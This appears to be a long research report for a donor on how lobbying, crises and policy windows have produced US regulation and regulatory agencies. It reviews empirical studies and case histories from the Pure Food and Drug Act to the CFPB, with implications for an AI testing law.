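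A study of a single climate bill, Waxman–Markey, found a much larger effect. The bill would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. The House passed it in 2009, but it never became law. Rode and a co-author used stock prices to forecast which companies would gain or lose from the bill, then compared those forecasts with each company's lobbying spending. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from the energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, reports that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55 percent to 42 percent. The expected winners spent more than the expected losers, but the losers' lobbying was more effective.

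Thirteen points is about 240 times Kang's average, partly because that average includes hundreds of obscure policies, while Waxman–Markey was a major bill with roughly even odds of passing. But the largest effect Kang estimated for any policy was 0.4 points, so the choice of model probably explains much of the gap. I would be wary of using either number for an AI bill.

 Both studies measure what businesses achieve, not citizen groups, though both suggest that opponents get more for their money than supporters do.

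### Lerner's conclusions

In *Informational Lobbying* (2020), Lerner reviewed the research on direct lobbying of Congress and gave a confidence level for each of five conclusions. Lerner withdrew two of them within three weeks of publication.

| Conclusion | Confidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying can change policy, compared with what would have happened without it | 85% | Kept |
| Groups with more resources are, in general, no more or less likely to succeed | 80% | Withdrawn by 17 August 2020 |
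| A dollar spent against a proposal does more than a dollar spent for it | 70% | Kept |
| Lobbying works better on issues that the public, or the legislator's constituents, care little about | 65% | Withdrawn by 11 August 2020 |
| The balance of lobbying matters, and groups that lobby more than their opponents are slightly more likely to win | 60% | Kept |

Lerner was most confident that lobbying has some effect, which would be true even if the effect were only Kang's twentieth of a percentage point. Lerner also knew of no controlled experiment on this kind of lobbying, and the null results from Camp and colleagues are a reason to be somewhat less confident now.

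The conclusion about resources rested largely on the 98 Washington issues, where money had little correlation with success. A reader, Jamie Harris, objected that Baumgartner and colleagues explained this by arguing that existing policy already reflects who had power in earlier rounds. If wealthy groups won their fights in the 1980s, they had less to fight for in 1999, and a four-year study would miss what their money had bought. Lerner agreed that the evidence did not justify even 50 percent confidence in the conclusion.

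### Influence that leaves no record

Counts of bills miss lobbying that keeps a proposal from becoming a bill. Political theorists call this control of the agenda the second "face" of power. The first is winning on particular issues, and the third is shaping what other people want. Animal Ask notes that few studies of lobbying try to measure the second or third. A business can also have influence without lobbying, because politicians want to keep employers happy.

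Kang accepts that the energy study takes the list of policies before Congress as given, although lobbyists may have helped to shape that list, and the mere presence of powerful groups in Washington may have kept some ideas off it. The tiny average effect therefore applies only after a policy has been formally introduced, and does not imply that a ban on lobbying would leave policy unchanged. For the donor, this means that a campaign that gets an AI testing bill written may achieve more than one that seeks votes later, but also that opponents may have stopped similar bills before they could be introduced and counted.

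Some researchers conclude that searching for a general success rate is a mistake. Frank Baumgartner has compared the study of lobbying to climate science, where one can understand the system without being able to forecast the weather on a given day. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, is more hopeful and distinguishes three methods. Researchers can follow a decision step by step to find where a group made a difference (process-tracing), ask the people involved who had influence, or compare the outcome with what each group wanted.

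Dür acknowledges that all three methods have weaknesses. Research cited by Animal Ask has found, for instance, that lobbyists tend to overrate their own success. Comparing outcomes with demands can mislead because a group that asks for twice what it expects will seem to have failed when it gets what it wanted. But Dür argues that the difficulty "should not be exaggerated" and that researchers can make progress by combining methods and collecting more data. The experiments on legislators support this view, since they measured an effect on votes. They also show that much work remains before anyone can give a donor a reliable estimate of the effect on laws.

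### How long a narrow win lasts

A small increase in the chance that a policy passes is worth more if the policy lasts. A campaign might win a law that the next legislature repeals, or one that would have passed a few years later anyway. To find out how often this happens, Freitas-Groff's *How long do policy changes matter* tracked more than 800 state policies that American voters had decided in close referendums since 1900.

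Freitas-Groff uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares policies that narrowly passed with policies that narrowly failed. A proposal that got 50.5 percent of the vote is probably much like one that got 49.5 percent, except that it became law. If the narrow winners are more likely to be in force decades later, passing is the likely cause. Freitas-Groff estimates that passing a referendum raises the chance that the policy is in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. Congressional and state legislation and referendums in other countries show similar persistence.

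This is a difference between winners and losers, so it already accounts for repeals and for proposals that failed at first and passed later. If a campaign raises the chance of a narrow win by two percentage points, it raises the chance that the policy is in force 20 years later by at least 0.8 percentage points. The gain is probably smaller for a very popular proposal, which would have a good chance of passing at the next attempt if it lost.

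The referendum data record whether a policy is still in force, but not whether it still has any benefit. An AI testing law could remain in force for decades after its required tests have stopped being useful.

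## How often do crises and other policy windows lead to new rules?

A success rate of 41 percent over four years averages quiet years with eventful ones. According to Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies how disasters change policy, Congress was deadlocked over oil spills for 14 years. Then the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later. Yearly forecasts based on the past record would have been accurate during the deadlock but far too low after the spill.

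There is no reliable general figure for how often crises lead to new rules. Histories of particular laws often trace them to a crisis. But a study of 85 countries, which started with disasters instead of laws, found that the hardest-hit countries improved their policies no more than the others did.

### Kingdon's three streams

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, gave the best-known account of policy windows in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Officials notice a problem when an indicator such as an accident rate gets worse, or after a focusing event, which is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event like an oil spill. Meanwhile, specialists draft proposals, often years before any politician wants one. Political conditions change separately, through elections and shifts in public opinion.

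Kingdon divided policymaking into problem, policy and politics streams, which he thought run largely separately. A policy window is a short period in which someone can join the streams and get a change that is normally blocked. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis call this opportunity "often fleeting". Policy entrepreneurs, the people who join the streams, tend to have a proposal already and to be looking for a problem to attach it to.

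After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States set up large programmes for science and technology education. *Taking Advantage of “Crisis”* (Baumgartner 2009) describes how these became the basis of general financial aid for college students, including a loan Baumgartner took out as a first-year student in 1976.

For an AI testing law, the three streams might be an accident that a test would have caught, a bill that advocates have already drafted, and a governor who has just won an election on the issue. If the bill isn't ready, the accident may still lead to a law, but people other than those advocates will write it.

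Kingdon's theory mainly explains how issues get onto the agenda. An open window raises $P(A)$, the chance that legislators take up an issue, but it may do less to raise $P(E \mid A)$, the chance that they then enact something. In *Alive and Kicking at 40*, Zohlnhöfer and Herweg count extending the theory to these later stages among the important advances of the past decade.

### Why policy changes in bursts

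Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the theory of punctuated equilibrium to explain why policy barely changes for long periods and then shifts abruptly. Much of their evidence comes from year-to-year changes in US federal spending on areas such as energy and housing.

In *Discrediting the Status Quo*, Baumgartner (2012) plotted almost 4,000 of these yearly changes, covering about 60 categories of spending from 1947 to 2008. Most lie between a 5 percent cut and a 15 percent increase. Moderate changes are unusual, but there are many extreme ones, including increases of more than 150 percent. Other researchers have found similar patterns in British and German national budgets and in Texas school districts.

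Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* that outside shocks cannot fully explain why budgets jump. Suppose officials watched many indicators of trouble and responded in proportion to the total. An extreme reading on one indicator would usually coincide with ordinary readings on the others, so the total would roughly follow a bell curve, even if no single indicator did.

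They tested this by simulating five indicators, none of them bell-shaped, with 10,000 random draws each. They measured the result by its kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and rises as extreme values become more common. When the indicators had equal weight, the kurtosis of the total was 2.94. When one indicator had 80 percent of the weight, it was 5.65. Jones and Baumgartner think that real officials behave in this lopsided way because their attention is limited. They fix on one sign of trouble, neglect the rest, and later have to catch up. (The argument assumes that the indicators are fairly independent. A war that moves all of them at once could produce extremes without any lapse of attention.)

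Political institutions add friction. In the simplest version of the model, a signal of strength $S$ produces a policy response

$$R = bS - C$$

where $b$ is a constant and $C$ is the cost of reaching a decision, such as the bargaining needed to get a bill through two chambers. Nothing happens until $bS$ exceeds $C$. If $b$ is 1 and $C$ is 10, a signal of 9 has no effect and a signal of 12 produces a response of 2.

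A fixed amount of resistance therefore explains why moderate pressure fails, but not why policy then jumps. Jones and Baumgartner add that the resistance depends on what opponents do. They can use the system to block a change, but they can also support it and push for even more. If the resistance disappeared once the change looked certain, a signal of 12 would produce a response of 12. Jones (2003) gives the example of President Truman, who had urged an expansion of Social Security, the federal pension programme, for years before signing one in 1950 that raised benefits by 77 percent.

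The 98 Washington lobbying issues fit this pattern, since few ended in a modest change. But budget changes are an imperfect guide to changes in law, because spending can rise sharply and soon fall again. In Baumgartner's 2009 figures, federal spending on disaster relief and insurance rose by 651 percent in 2005, the year of Hurricane Katrina, and fell by 91 percent in 2006.

Baumgartner used the same figures to examine how many of the largest jumps resulted from a crisis, and found mixed evidence. Most of the largest changes in total federal spending between 1791 and 1988 came during major wars, led by a 609 percent increase in 1862. The link is much weaker in the narrower spending categories since 1947. For example, Medicare's budget rose by almost 300 percent in 1967, when the programme was new, with no obvious crisis. Years of neglecting a problem can build enough pressure to cause a large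 change without any outside shock.

### Earthquakes, hurricanes and aviation security

Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. For most disasters, more damage and news coverage went with more attention to the problems they revealed, according to *Thomas A. Birkland*, the Scholars Strategy Network's profile of his work. What happened after that differed by field.

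Earthquakes changed policy far more often than hurricanes did. In a lecture, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, Birkland (2005) identified six American earthquakes between 1925 and 1994 that each triggered policy change. He knew of only one hurricane with as much influence on state policy, Andrew in 1992, after which Florida strengthened its building code.

The lecture also lists 15 laws and programmes, nearly all Californian, and the earthquake that prompted each. The 1971 San Fernando earthquake prompted five of them, including laws on hospital safety and on building near faults. Two followed the Mexico City earthquake of 1985, so a focusing event can lead to a law in another country.

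Earthquakes prompted all the laws on the list, but they don't always lead to legislation. The list has no law from 1906, when an earthquake destroyed much of San Francisco. Local boosters denied the danger, and the main lasting result Birkland mentions is the founding of a scientific society.

Birkland attributes the difference partly to the experts involved. A large community of scientists and engineers pressed for a national earthquake programme and got one in 1977. The community working on hurricanes was smaller, and a programme for wind hazards came only in 2004. Large earthquakes also kept striking the same state, and much of the remedy was engineering. Protection from hurricanes relies more on restricting where people build, which is generally unpopular.

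The experts also seem to have kept earthquakes in the news between disasters. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland counted *New York Times* stories on earthquakes and hurricanes from January 1990 to October 2002. Of the 345 earthquake stories, 210 were not about a particular earthquake, while only 13 of the 376 hurricane stories were not about a particular hurricane.

A crisis can lead to rules that people debated after earlier crises. *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change* (Warnement 2015, a conference draft) describes Birkland's finding that the losses of Pan Am 103 in 1988 and TWA Flight 800 in 1996 had already prompted debate over many of the aviation security measures the government adopted after 11 September 2001. Someone judging those proposals in 2000 would have counted several as failures.

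Even when a disaster produces a law, it may not be the one experts wanted. In American disaster policy, relief for victims has been much easier to get than prevention. From 1988 to mid-1996, spending on the main federal programme for reducing future damage was less than 2 percent of spending on general disaster relief. Birkland attributes the imbalance to the larger political rewards of helping victims quickly. An AI accident might likewise lead to compensation for the people harmed but no new testing.

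### The Exxon Valdez and Hurricane Katrina

The Exxon Valdez spill closely fits Kingdon's account. It drew attention to the problem, and outrage at the visible damage changed the politics. The debate over what to do was already fourteen years old. The resulting act required new tankers to have double hulls and made companies liable for more of the cost of a spill.

Unlike the grounding of the tanker, which killed nobody, Hurricane Katrina killed more than a thousand people in 2005. Yet *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) lists Katrina, along with Hurricane Sandy and American mass shootings, among the crises that perhaps led to no significant regulatory change. The "perhaps" is necessary because Congress reorganised the federal disaster agency in 2006, although the largest immediate response was the surge in relief spending.

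The spill changed the rules more than Katrina did, and deaths and publicity cannot explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the Oil Pollution Act placed its costs on one industry, which the public blamed, and a technical remedy was available. Stricter rules after Katrina would have imposed costs on many households and local governments along the coast. Two cases are too few to establish this explanation, but it is consistent with Birkland's comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes.

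### Comparing crises across countries

Most of this evidence is American. The discussion of Katrina comes from the closing chapter of *Policy Shock* (2017), a book edited by Edward Balleisen and three colleagues that compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. The project's programme (Balleisen 2014) lists studies of North Sea oil spills, of nuclear accidents as seen from France, Germany and Japan, and of the Great Depression in Britain, France and the United States.

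The responses ranged from cosmetic measures that hid inaction to tighter safety standards. Some governments strengthened incentives or required companies to disclose more, and others reorganised their institutions, sometimes by creating a new agency. Counting all of these as "regulation followed" would give a cosmetic measure the same weight as a strict standard.

The book can't show how often crises lead to new rules, because its editors wanted to study how rules change after a crisis and so chose cases in which some regulatory change typically did follow. They also point out that some rules need no crisis. Their example is the Acid Rain Program of 1990, the system of tradable sulphur dioxide permits that Teles and Schmitt counted among the reforms that lasted.

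### What happens when the count starts from disasters

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) combined data on 10,976 natural hazard events with 85 governments' ratings of their own progress on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk. It compared each country's average rating for 2007–2011 with its average for 2011–2015, and measured the disasters of the earlier period against the country's long-term average.

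About three quarters of the countries reported improvement. But those with more frequent or severe disasters than usual did not improve more, and if anything improved slightly less. Chile and Japan both had far more disaster deaths than their long-term averages, but Chile's rating rose by 0.85 on a five-point scale while Japan's hardly moved.

This is the best evidence here against expecting a disaster to bring reform, but it has weaknesses. A disaster may expose a government's failings and lead it to rate itself more harshly, which would hide real improvements. The ratings also cover much more than new laws. An average over thousands of events, many of them ordinary floods and storms, is weak evidence about the rare disaster that dominates politics for a year.

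### What windows do to a forecast

A simple model with two kinds of year shows how windows affect a forecast. Let $w$ be the chance that a window is open in a given year, $p_1$ the chance of enactment in a year with a window, and $p_0$ the chance in a year without one. The overall chance for a year is

$$p = w\,p_1 + (1-w)\,p_0$$

Suppose $w$ is 15 percent, $p_1$ is 60 percent and $p_0$ is 4 percent. Then $p$ is 12.4 percent, and the chance of success within four years is $1-(1-0.124)^4$, or 41 percent. These inputs are invented so that the result matches the share of the 98 lobbying issues on which policy changed. The 41 percent breaks down as follows.

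| Years with a window, out of four | How often this happens | Chance of success within the four years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 15% |
| One | 37% | 65% |
| Two or more | 11% | 86% |

If windows open at random and nobody can predict them, 41 percent is still the right forecast for the next four years. It is the wrong forecast for someone who knows whether a window is open. A rate taken from an unusual period can also mislead. A researcher who studied four years without a window would estimate the chance at 15 percent and might conclude that the cause was nearly hopeless.

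Different combinations of how often windows open and how likely success is with and without one can produce the same overall success rate. If windows opened in 40 percent of years, and the chance of success was 25 percent in those years and 4 percent in the others, the overall rate would also be 12.4 percent a year. Advocates should plan differently in the two cases, because they must be ready for a window if windows are rare but can expect several tries if they are common.

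Windows also affect how much a grant achieves. Suppose that a campaign raises the chance of success in a window year from 50 to 60 percent and makes no difference in other years. Averaged over all years, it adds only 1.5 percentage points per year. A two-year grant, like the one our donor is considering, has a 72 percent chance of including no window. If the donor judged grantees by laws passed after two years, many good groups would lose their funding before they had a chance to succeed.

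The donor could save money by waiting for a window before funding the campaign. That works only if the group can hire staff and draft a bill before the window closes, and the histories of oil spills and aviation security suggest that much of the useful work happens before it opens. A donor who believes a window for AI is already open should use an estimate of $p_1$ instead of the average.

### Can anyone recognise a window in advance?

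Critics can object that people identify windows only in hindsight. When a law passes, a historian can nearly always find a crisis that came before it, and when a bill fails, the historian can say the window never opened. If a window counts as open only when something passes, $p_1$ is 100 percent by definition and useless for forecasting.

Birkland's list of earthquake laws links a Californian law of 1986 to an earthquake in 1983, and the national earthquake programme of 1977 to several events, including the Alaska earthquake of 1964. If the gap can be as long as 13 years, almost any earthquake law can be linked to an earlier earthquake, whether or not the earthquake led to it.

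The best reply is to define the window without considering whether new rules followed. Under Birkland's definition, a potential focusing event is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come, and the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. A researcher can apply these tests within days of an event, set a deadline for any response, and then count the laws passed by then. Elections are easier to identify as windows because their dates are known in advance.

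The objection does not weaken the budget evidence either, because Baumgartner and Jones found the bursts without labelling any year as a window. One can therefore reasonably expect change to come in bursts while doubting that anyone can predict the next one. Estimates of $p_1$ from case histories are probably too high, and the results from Nohrstedt and colleagues are a reason to lower them.

Baumgartner also raises the possibility that some crisis is always occurring, which would let advocates use whichever one comes along to justify a change they already wanted. If so, the frequency of disasters is a poor measure of $w$, and the chance of a window depends partly on whether anyone has a proposal ready.

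## How have new regulatory agencies come about?

Seven laws and one presidential plan created or greatly strengthened the American regulators of drugs, finance, pollution and nuclear power. Seven of the eight came within two years of a scandal or crisis, yet half of the ideas behind them were more than ten years old. These cases give only limited support for drafting a proposal for an AI regulator and waiting for a scandal or crisis, because all eight succeeded and Congress has also turned down well-prepared proposals, including one for a consumer protection agency that had the president's support.

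### Drugs

In 1880 the chief chemist of the Department of Agriculture recommended a national food and drug law. Over the next 25 years, members of Congress introduced more than 100 bills without passing a general one. Whiskey blenders and the makers of patent medicines, many of which contained undisclosed alcohol or opium, fought the bills. Magazines exposed the medicines in 1905, and early in 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted readers with its account of Chicago's meatpacking plants. The Pure Food and Drug Act, signed that June, banned adulterated and mislabelled products from interstate trade but didn't require companies to test new drugs before selling them.

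Officials in Franklin Roosevelt's administration drafted a stronger food and drug law in 1933. Drug and cosmetics companies opposed it, with help from newspapers that carried their advertisements, and it stalled for more than four years. In the autumn of 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. Congress then added to the bill a requirement that companies show a drug to be safe before selling it, and passed it in June 1938.

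The 1962 drug law began as an attempt to lower drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the industry in 1959 and introduced a bill in 1961, which manufacturers resisted. In July 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, and that an FDA reviewer had kept it off the American market. Three months later Congress required companies to prove that a drug works and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Thalidomide was unsafe rather than ineffective, but Kefauver's bill already contained the effectiveness requirement. Congress dropped most of the bill's measures to lower prices.

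The US began requiring honest drug labels in 1906 but didn't require safety tests until 1938, 32 years later. If AI regulation follows the same course, the donor's testing law may be the second or third to pass, after weaker laws that only require companies to disclose information.

### Finance

In 1913, a House committee that had investigated Wall Street recommended federal rules for stock exchanges. Congress did not act on this until June 1934, nearly five years after the 1929 crash, when it passed the Securities Exchange Act. By then, Senate hearings had exposed bankers' misconduct and a new president had taken office. Richard Whitney, president of the New York Stock Exchange, led the opposition to the bill. The act created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which could make listed companies disclose their finances and could act against market manipulation.

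Outside oversight of auditors took even longer. In 1978 Representative John Moss proposed a federal body to register and discipline the auditors of public companies, but his bill failed and the profession went on policing itself. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, and the House passed a fairly mild bill the following April. In late June the telephone company WorldCom admitted to accounting fraud worth $3.8 billion. Within three weeks the Senate passed a tougher bill by 97 votes to none, over the objections of the accounting profession. The resulting law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. It is legally a private non-profit corporation supervised by the SEC.

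The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took much less time to establish. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed such an agency in a 2007 article. The financial crisis became acute in September 2008, and the Dodd–Frank Act created the bureau in July 2010, despite opposition from banks and the US Chamber of Commerce. The bureau can write rules for consumer loans, examine large lenders and take them to court.

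### The environment and nuclear power

President Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) through a reorganisation plan, without an act of Congress. An advisory council recommended the agency to him in the spring of 1970, after an oil spill off Santa Barbara in 1969 and a surge of public concern about pollution. Nixon sent the plan to Congress in July, and the agency opened in December. The main resistance came from departments that stood to lose staff. At that time, such plans took effect unless Congress acted to stop them, as Lewis (2004) explains in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*. By Lewis's account, presidents lost this power after a Supreme Court decision in 1983, so a campaign for an AI regulator could not count on the same route.

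The plan moved existing programmes on air, water, pesticides and radiation from other departments to the EPA. Most of the agency's important powers came from separate laws, beginning with the Clean Air Act amendments passed in the month the agency opened.

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the nuclear power industry and regulated its safety. A University of Michigan study recommended a separate regulator in 1961, but the commission kept both jobs. Critics attacked its record on reactor safety in the early 1970s, but the government split the commission only after the oil embargo of 1973, when it wanted a single agency to develop new sources of energy. The Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974 moved the commission's research into a new energy agency and its licensing and safety work into an independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

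Most of these bodies grew out of existing regulators or took over some of their work. The drug laws gave more power to an existing bureau, the SEC took over enforcement of a 1933 securities law from another commission, and the CFPB absorbed work from several banking regulators. For AI, this suggests that expanding an existing office is a more common route than creating a wholly new agency, although eight hand-picked cases can't show how much more common.

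### The consumer agency

In the 1970s Ralph Nader, the best-known consumer advocate in the United States, campaigned for a federal agency that would represent consumers but not regulate anything. Nader (1972) described a staff of lawyers, economists and scientists who would argue before other federal agencies for lower utility rates and safer food, drugs and cars. He named the Grocery Manufacturers of America, Procter & Gamble and the national Chamber of Commerce as leaders of the opposition.

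In 1970 the Senate voted 74 to 4 for a bill to create a consumer protection agency, but the bill died in a House committee. The House passed its own version by 344 to 44 on 14 October 1971, as its sponsor, Holifield (1973), recalled in *Consumer Protection Agency* when he reintroduced it. Opponents in the Senate stopped that version in 1972 with a filibuster, prolonging debate to prevent a vote. Nader, in *Nixon and Big Business Block Consumer Bills*, also blamed White House lobbying.

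The House passed a similar bill in 1974 by 293 to 94, a vote recorded in a Ford White House memo, Needham's *Consumer Protection Legislation* (1975). In the Senate, supporters fell two votes short of the two-thirds needed to end another filibuster. In 1975 both chambers passed versions of the bill, the Senate by 61 to 28 and the House by only 208 to 199. President Ford opposed the agency and had threatened a veto, and Congress never sent him a final bill.

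Jimmy Carter's election removed the threat of a veto. By September 1977, a 95-member coalition had been pressing for the agency for eight and a half years, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Consumers Rain Nickels on Congress*. The House Democratic leadership backed the bill, and observers had expected it to pass easily that year until the Chamber of Commerce led a large lobbying effort against it.

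On 8 February 1978 the House rejected the bill by 227 votes to 189. The proposal was modest by then. According to *95th Congress > House > Vote 747*, a page in Voteview's database of congressional votes, the office would have taken over at least $11 million worth of existing functions and closed after five years. The page also describes a rival amendment that would instead have put a consumer counsel in each of 23 major departments and agencies.

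Among House members who voted, support for the agency fell from 89 percent in 1971 to 76 percent in 1974, 51 percent in 1975 and 45 percent in 1978. The bills differed, so the comparison is rough, but surprisingly, support was lowest when the president was ready to sign. One explanation is that members could vote yes to please consumers without creating anything that business would have to deal with, as long as the Senate or the president was likely to block the agency, but by 1978 their votes could create it. If this is right, easy passage through one chamber is weak evidence that a proposal can become law, and AI advocates should be careful about reading much into a lopsided vote on a bill that a governor has promised to veto.

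The people involved explained the defeat differently. The National Association of Manufacturers told its members that "Business deserves all the credit" for alerting Congress to the growth of bureaucracy, according to an article from the time carried by Common Dreams (2023). In *Post Mortem on the Consumer Agency's Defeat*, Nader blamed campaign money, writing that members of Congress and their staff had said privately that they had no quarrel with the bill but could not risk alienating business donors. Nick Rahall's office said in a press release (1978) that the West Virginia Democrat opposed the bill because existing agencies ought to be doing the work already and a new one would cost taxpayers $32 million.

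Each of these accounts suits whoever gave it, since a lobby group wants its members to think their fees were well spent, and a defeated advocate would rather blame donors than the proposal. The fall in support since 1971 fits a growing business campaign, but it also fits Rahall's complaint, because distrust of government was rising in the same years. Twenty members changing sides would have reversed the result, so any one of several causes could have been enough.

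The agency's broad scope may also have hurt it. Because it could have intervened in the business of nearly every regulator, nearly every industry had a reason to object. A Heritage Foundation analysis, for instance, mentioned fears that it would add to delays in licensing nuclear plants. The CFPB has far stronger powers but covers only finance, so it faced a narrower set of opponents, and Congress created it when the public was angry with them.

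One chamber or the other passed the agency five times in seven years, but as a campaign it counts as a single failure.

### Other agencies that Congress did not create

There is no standard list of proposed agencies that Congress never created, but examples are easy to find. In 1974 Senator Sam Ervin's privacy bill included a Federal Privacy Board to oversee the government's handling of personal data. The Privacy Act that passed that December replaced the board with a temporary study commission. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's 2020 bill to create a Data Protection Agency failed. Since the 1990s several members of Congress have tried to merge the federal government's scattered food inspectors into a single food safety agency. Presidents Nixon and Carter each proposed a Department of Natural Resources, but Congress never created one.

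Some of these proposals failed even though they came during or after a crisis. Ervin's bill came in the year Nixon resigned over Watergate. In 1993 contaminated hamburgers killed four children and sickened hundreds of people, and the government responded with stricter meat inspection but no new agency. Gillibrand's bill followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy had used the data of millions of Facebook users. Looking only at the eight successes could wrongly suggest that a well-timed scandal is enough to create an agency.

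Adding these four failures (counting privacy as one) to the eight successes gives a success rate of 67 percent. That figure is useless as a base rate, because the successes were chosen for being famous and a little more searching through old committee reports would turn up more failures.

Even whether a campaign counts as a success or a failure depends on when the count is made. In 1979 the audit board would have counted as a failure, and the food and drug law would have counted as one for 25 years. Some of today's failures will presumably succeed later too. A fair study would have to start with every agency proposed in, say, the 1970s and follow each for several decades.

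### What happens to agencies after they are created

An early study by Herbert Kaufman of how often agencies disappear looked at 421 federal agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973. It found that only 27 had disappeared, which supported the common belief that agencies almost never do. But Kaufman's list left out every agency that appeared after 1923 and disappeared before 1973.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) used the government's manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, from cabinet departments down to large offices. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59 percent) had ceased to exist, though the paper's abstract gives the figure as 62 percent.

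The 59 percent figure overstates how often the government gives up a task, because some of these deaths were only reorganisations. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, a new board took over its remaining work. The Drug Enforcement Administration replaced four narcotics agencies, as supporters of tougher enforcement had wanted. The break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission would also count as a death by this definition, although it gave critics the separate regulator they had asked for.

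Regulators lasted longer than other agencies. In the 2004 paper, Lewis estimates that a regulatory agency has a 48 percent chance of surviving for fifty years, compared with 25 percent for otherwise similar agencies. The data cover only 52 years, so these figures depend heavily on the statistical model. Greasley and Hanretty, in *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism*, followed 723 British public bodies between 1985 and 2008 and also found a lower risk of closure among those that governments had set up to make their regulatory commitments credible.

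In the 2002 study, agencies that Congress created by law were about half as likely to be terminated as those created by executive action. The risk of termination was about 67 percent higher when the president was from a different party than the president who held office when the agency was created. It was highest when one party had controlled both Congress and the presidency at the agency's creation and the other party later controlled both. An AI office that a sympathetic president creates by executive order may therefore be quick to set up, but it is also easier to terminate than one created by law.

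Congress can protect an agency by giving its leaders fixed terms, reserving seats for both parties or keeping its budget request away from the president's budget office. Lewis found that agencies with these protections lasted longer. The suggested reason is that they stay closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close them. A coalition strong enough to win these protections may also be strong enough to defend the agency later. Lewis adjusted for each agency's function and the party balance when it was created, but had no direct measure of its support among the groups it served.

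The Office of Technology Assessment shows how vulnerable a small expert body can be to closure. Congress created it in 1972 to give members technical advice, and a new Republican majority closed it in 1995. Bimber (1998) argues in *The Death of an Agency* that Congress chose to close this office because it had a tiny budget, little visibility and no constituency to defend it. The office was an adviser rather than a regulator, but a small government office for testing AI models could easily have the same weaknesses.

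### The attempt to shrink the CFPB

An agency can also lose most of its capacity without being abolished. The second Trump administration first tried to cut up to 90 percent of the CFPB's staff, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash* (2026), and a federal judge temporarily barred the mass dismissals in March 2025. That July, Congress lowered the cap on the bureau's Federal Reserve funding from 12 to 6.5 percent, according to the car dealers' association NIADA.

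In March 2026 the administration asked the courts to allow a smaller cut to the CFPB's staff, from 1,174 employees to 556. The appeals court refused to let the cut go ahead immediately and sent the plan back to the lower court (Orrick, *En banc D.C. Circuit denies CFPB motion to modify stay*, 2026). In July the lower court paused the case (Orrick, *District court grants partial stay of CFPB reduction-in-force litigation pending director confirmation*, 2026). The pause lasts until 60 days after the Senate confirms a new director or until 3 January 2027, whichever comes first. The ban on mass dismissals keeps staffing at its current level during the pause (National Law Review, *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan*, 2026).

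The nominee for director is Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive who was the bureau's deputy director in Trump's first term. A Senate committee approved his nomination by 13 votes to 11 on 17 September, and the administration has said he will consider whether to pursue the dismissals (Reuters, *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog*, 2026). Later that month a federal judge ruled that the administration's 2025 attempt to halt the bureau's funding was unlawful and unconstitutional. Two other judges had reached similar decisions (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026).

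The bureau's creators had tried to protect it from this kind of pressure by funding it outside the annual budget process and allowing the president to remove its director only for good cause. The Supreme Court struck down the removal limit in 2020, and Congress cut the funding with a simple majority. In Lewis's data, a bureau with 556 employees would still count as surviving. A donor who cares about enforcement, the factor $P(F \mid A,E)$ in the chain of stages, should therefore treat survival rates as an upper limit.

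### What the cases can support

| Agency or law | First serious proposal | Trigger | Main opponents | Outcome | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Food and Drug Act | 1880 | Magazine exposés and *The Jungle*, 1905–1906 | Patent medicine makers, whiskey blenders | Enacted 1906, after 26 years | Ban mislabelled and adulterated products |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | 1933 | Poisonous medicine, 1937 | Drug and cosmetics makers, newspapers | Enacted 1938, after 5 years | Require proof of safety before sale |
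| Drug amendments | 1961 | Thalidomide, 1962 | Drug manufacturers | Enacted 1962, after 1 year | Require proof of effectiveness and FDA approval |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 1913 | Crash of 1929 and Senate hearings | New York Stock Exchange | Enacted 1934, after 21 years | Require disclosure, act against manipulation |
| Audit oversight board | 1978 | Enron and WorldCom, 2001–2002 | Accounting profession | Enacted 2002, after 24 years | Set standards, inspect and punish auditors |
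| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 2007 | Financial crisis, 2008 | Banks, Chamber of Commerce | Enacted 2010, after 3 years | Write rules, examine lenders, sue |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1970 | Oil spill of 1969 and public concern | Departments losing staff | Created 1970, in under a year | Run existing programmes, with new laws to follow |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 1961 | Oil embargo, 1973 | Atomic Energy Commission | Enacted 1974, after 13 years | License and inspect reactors |
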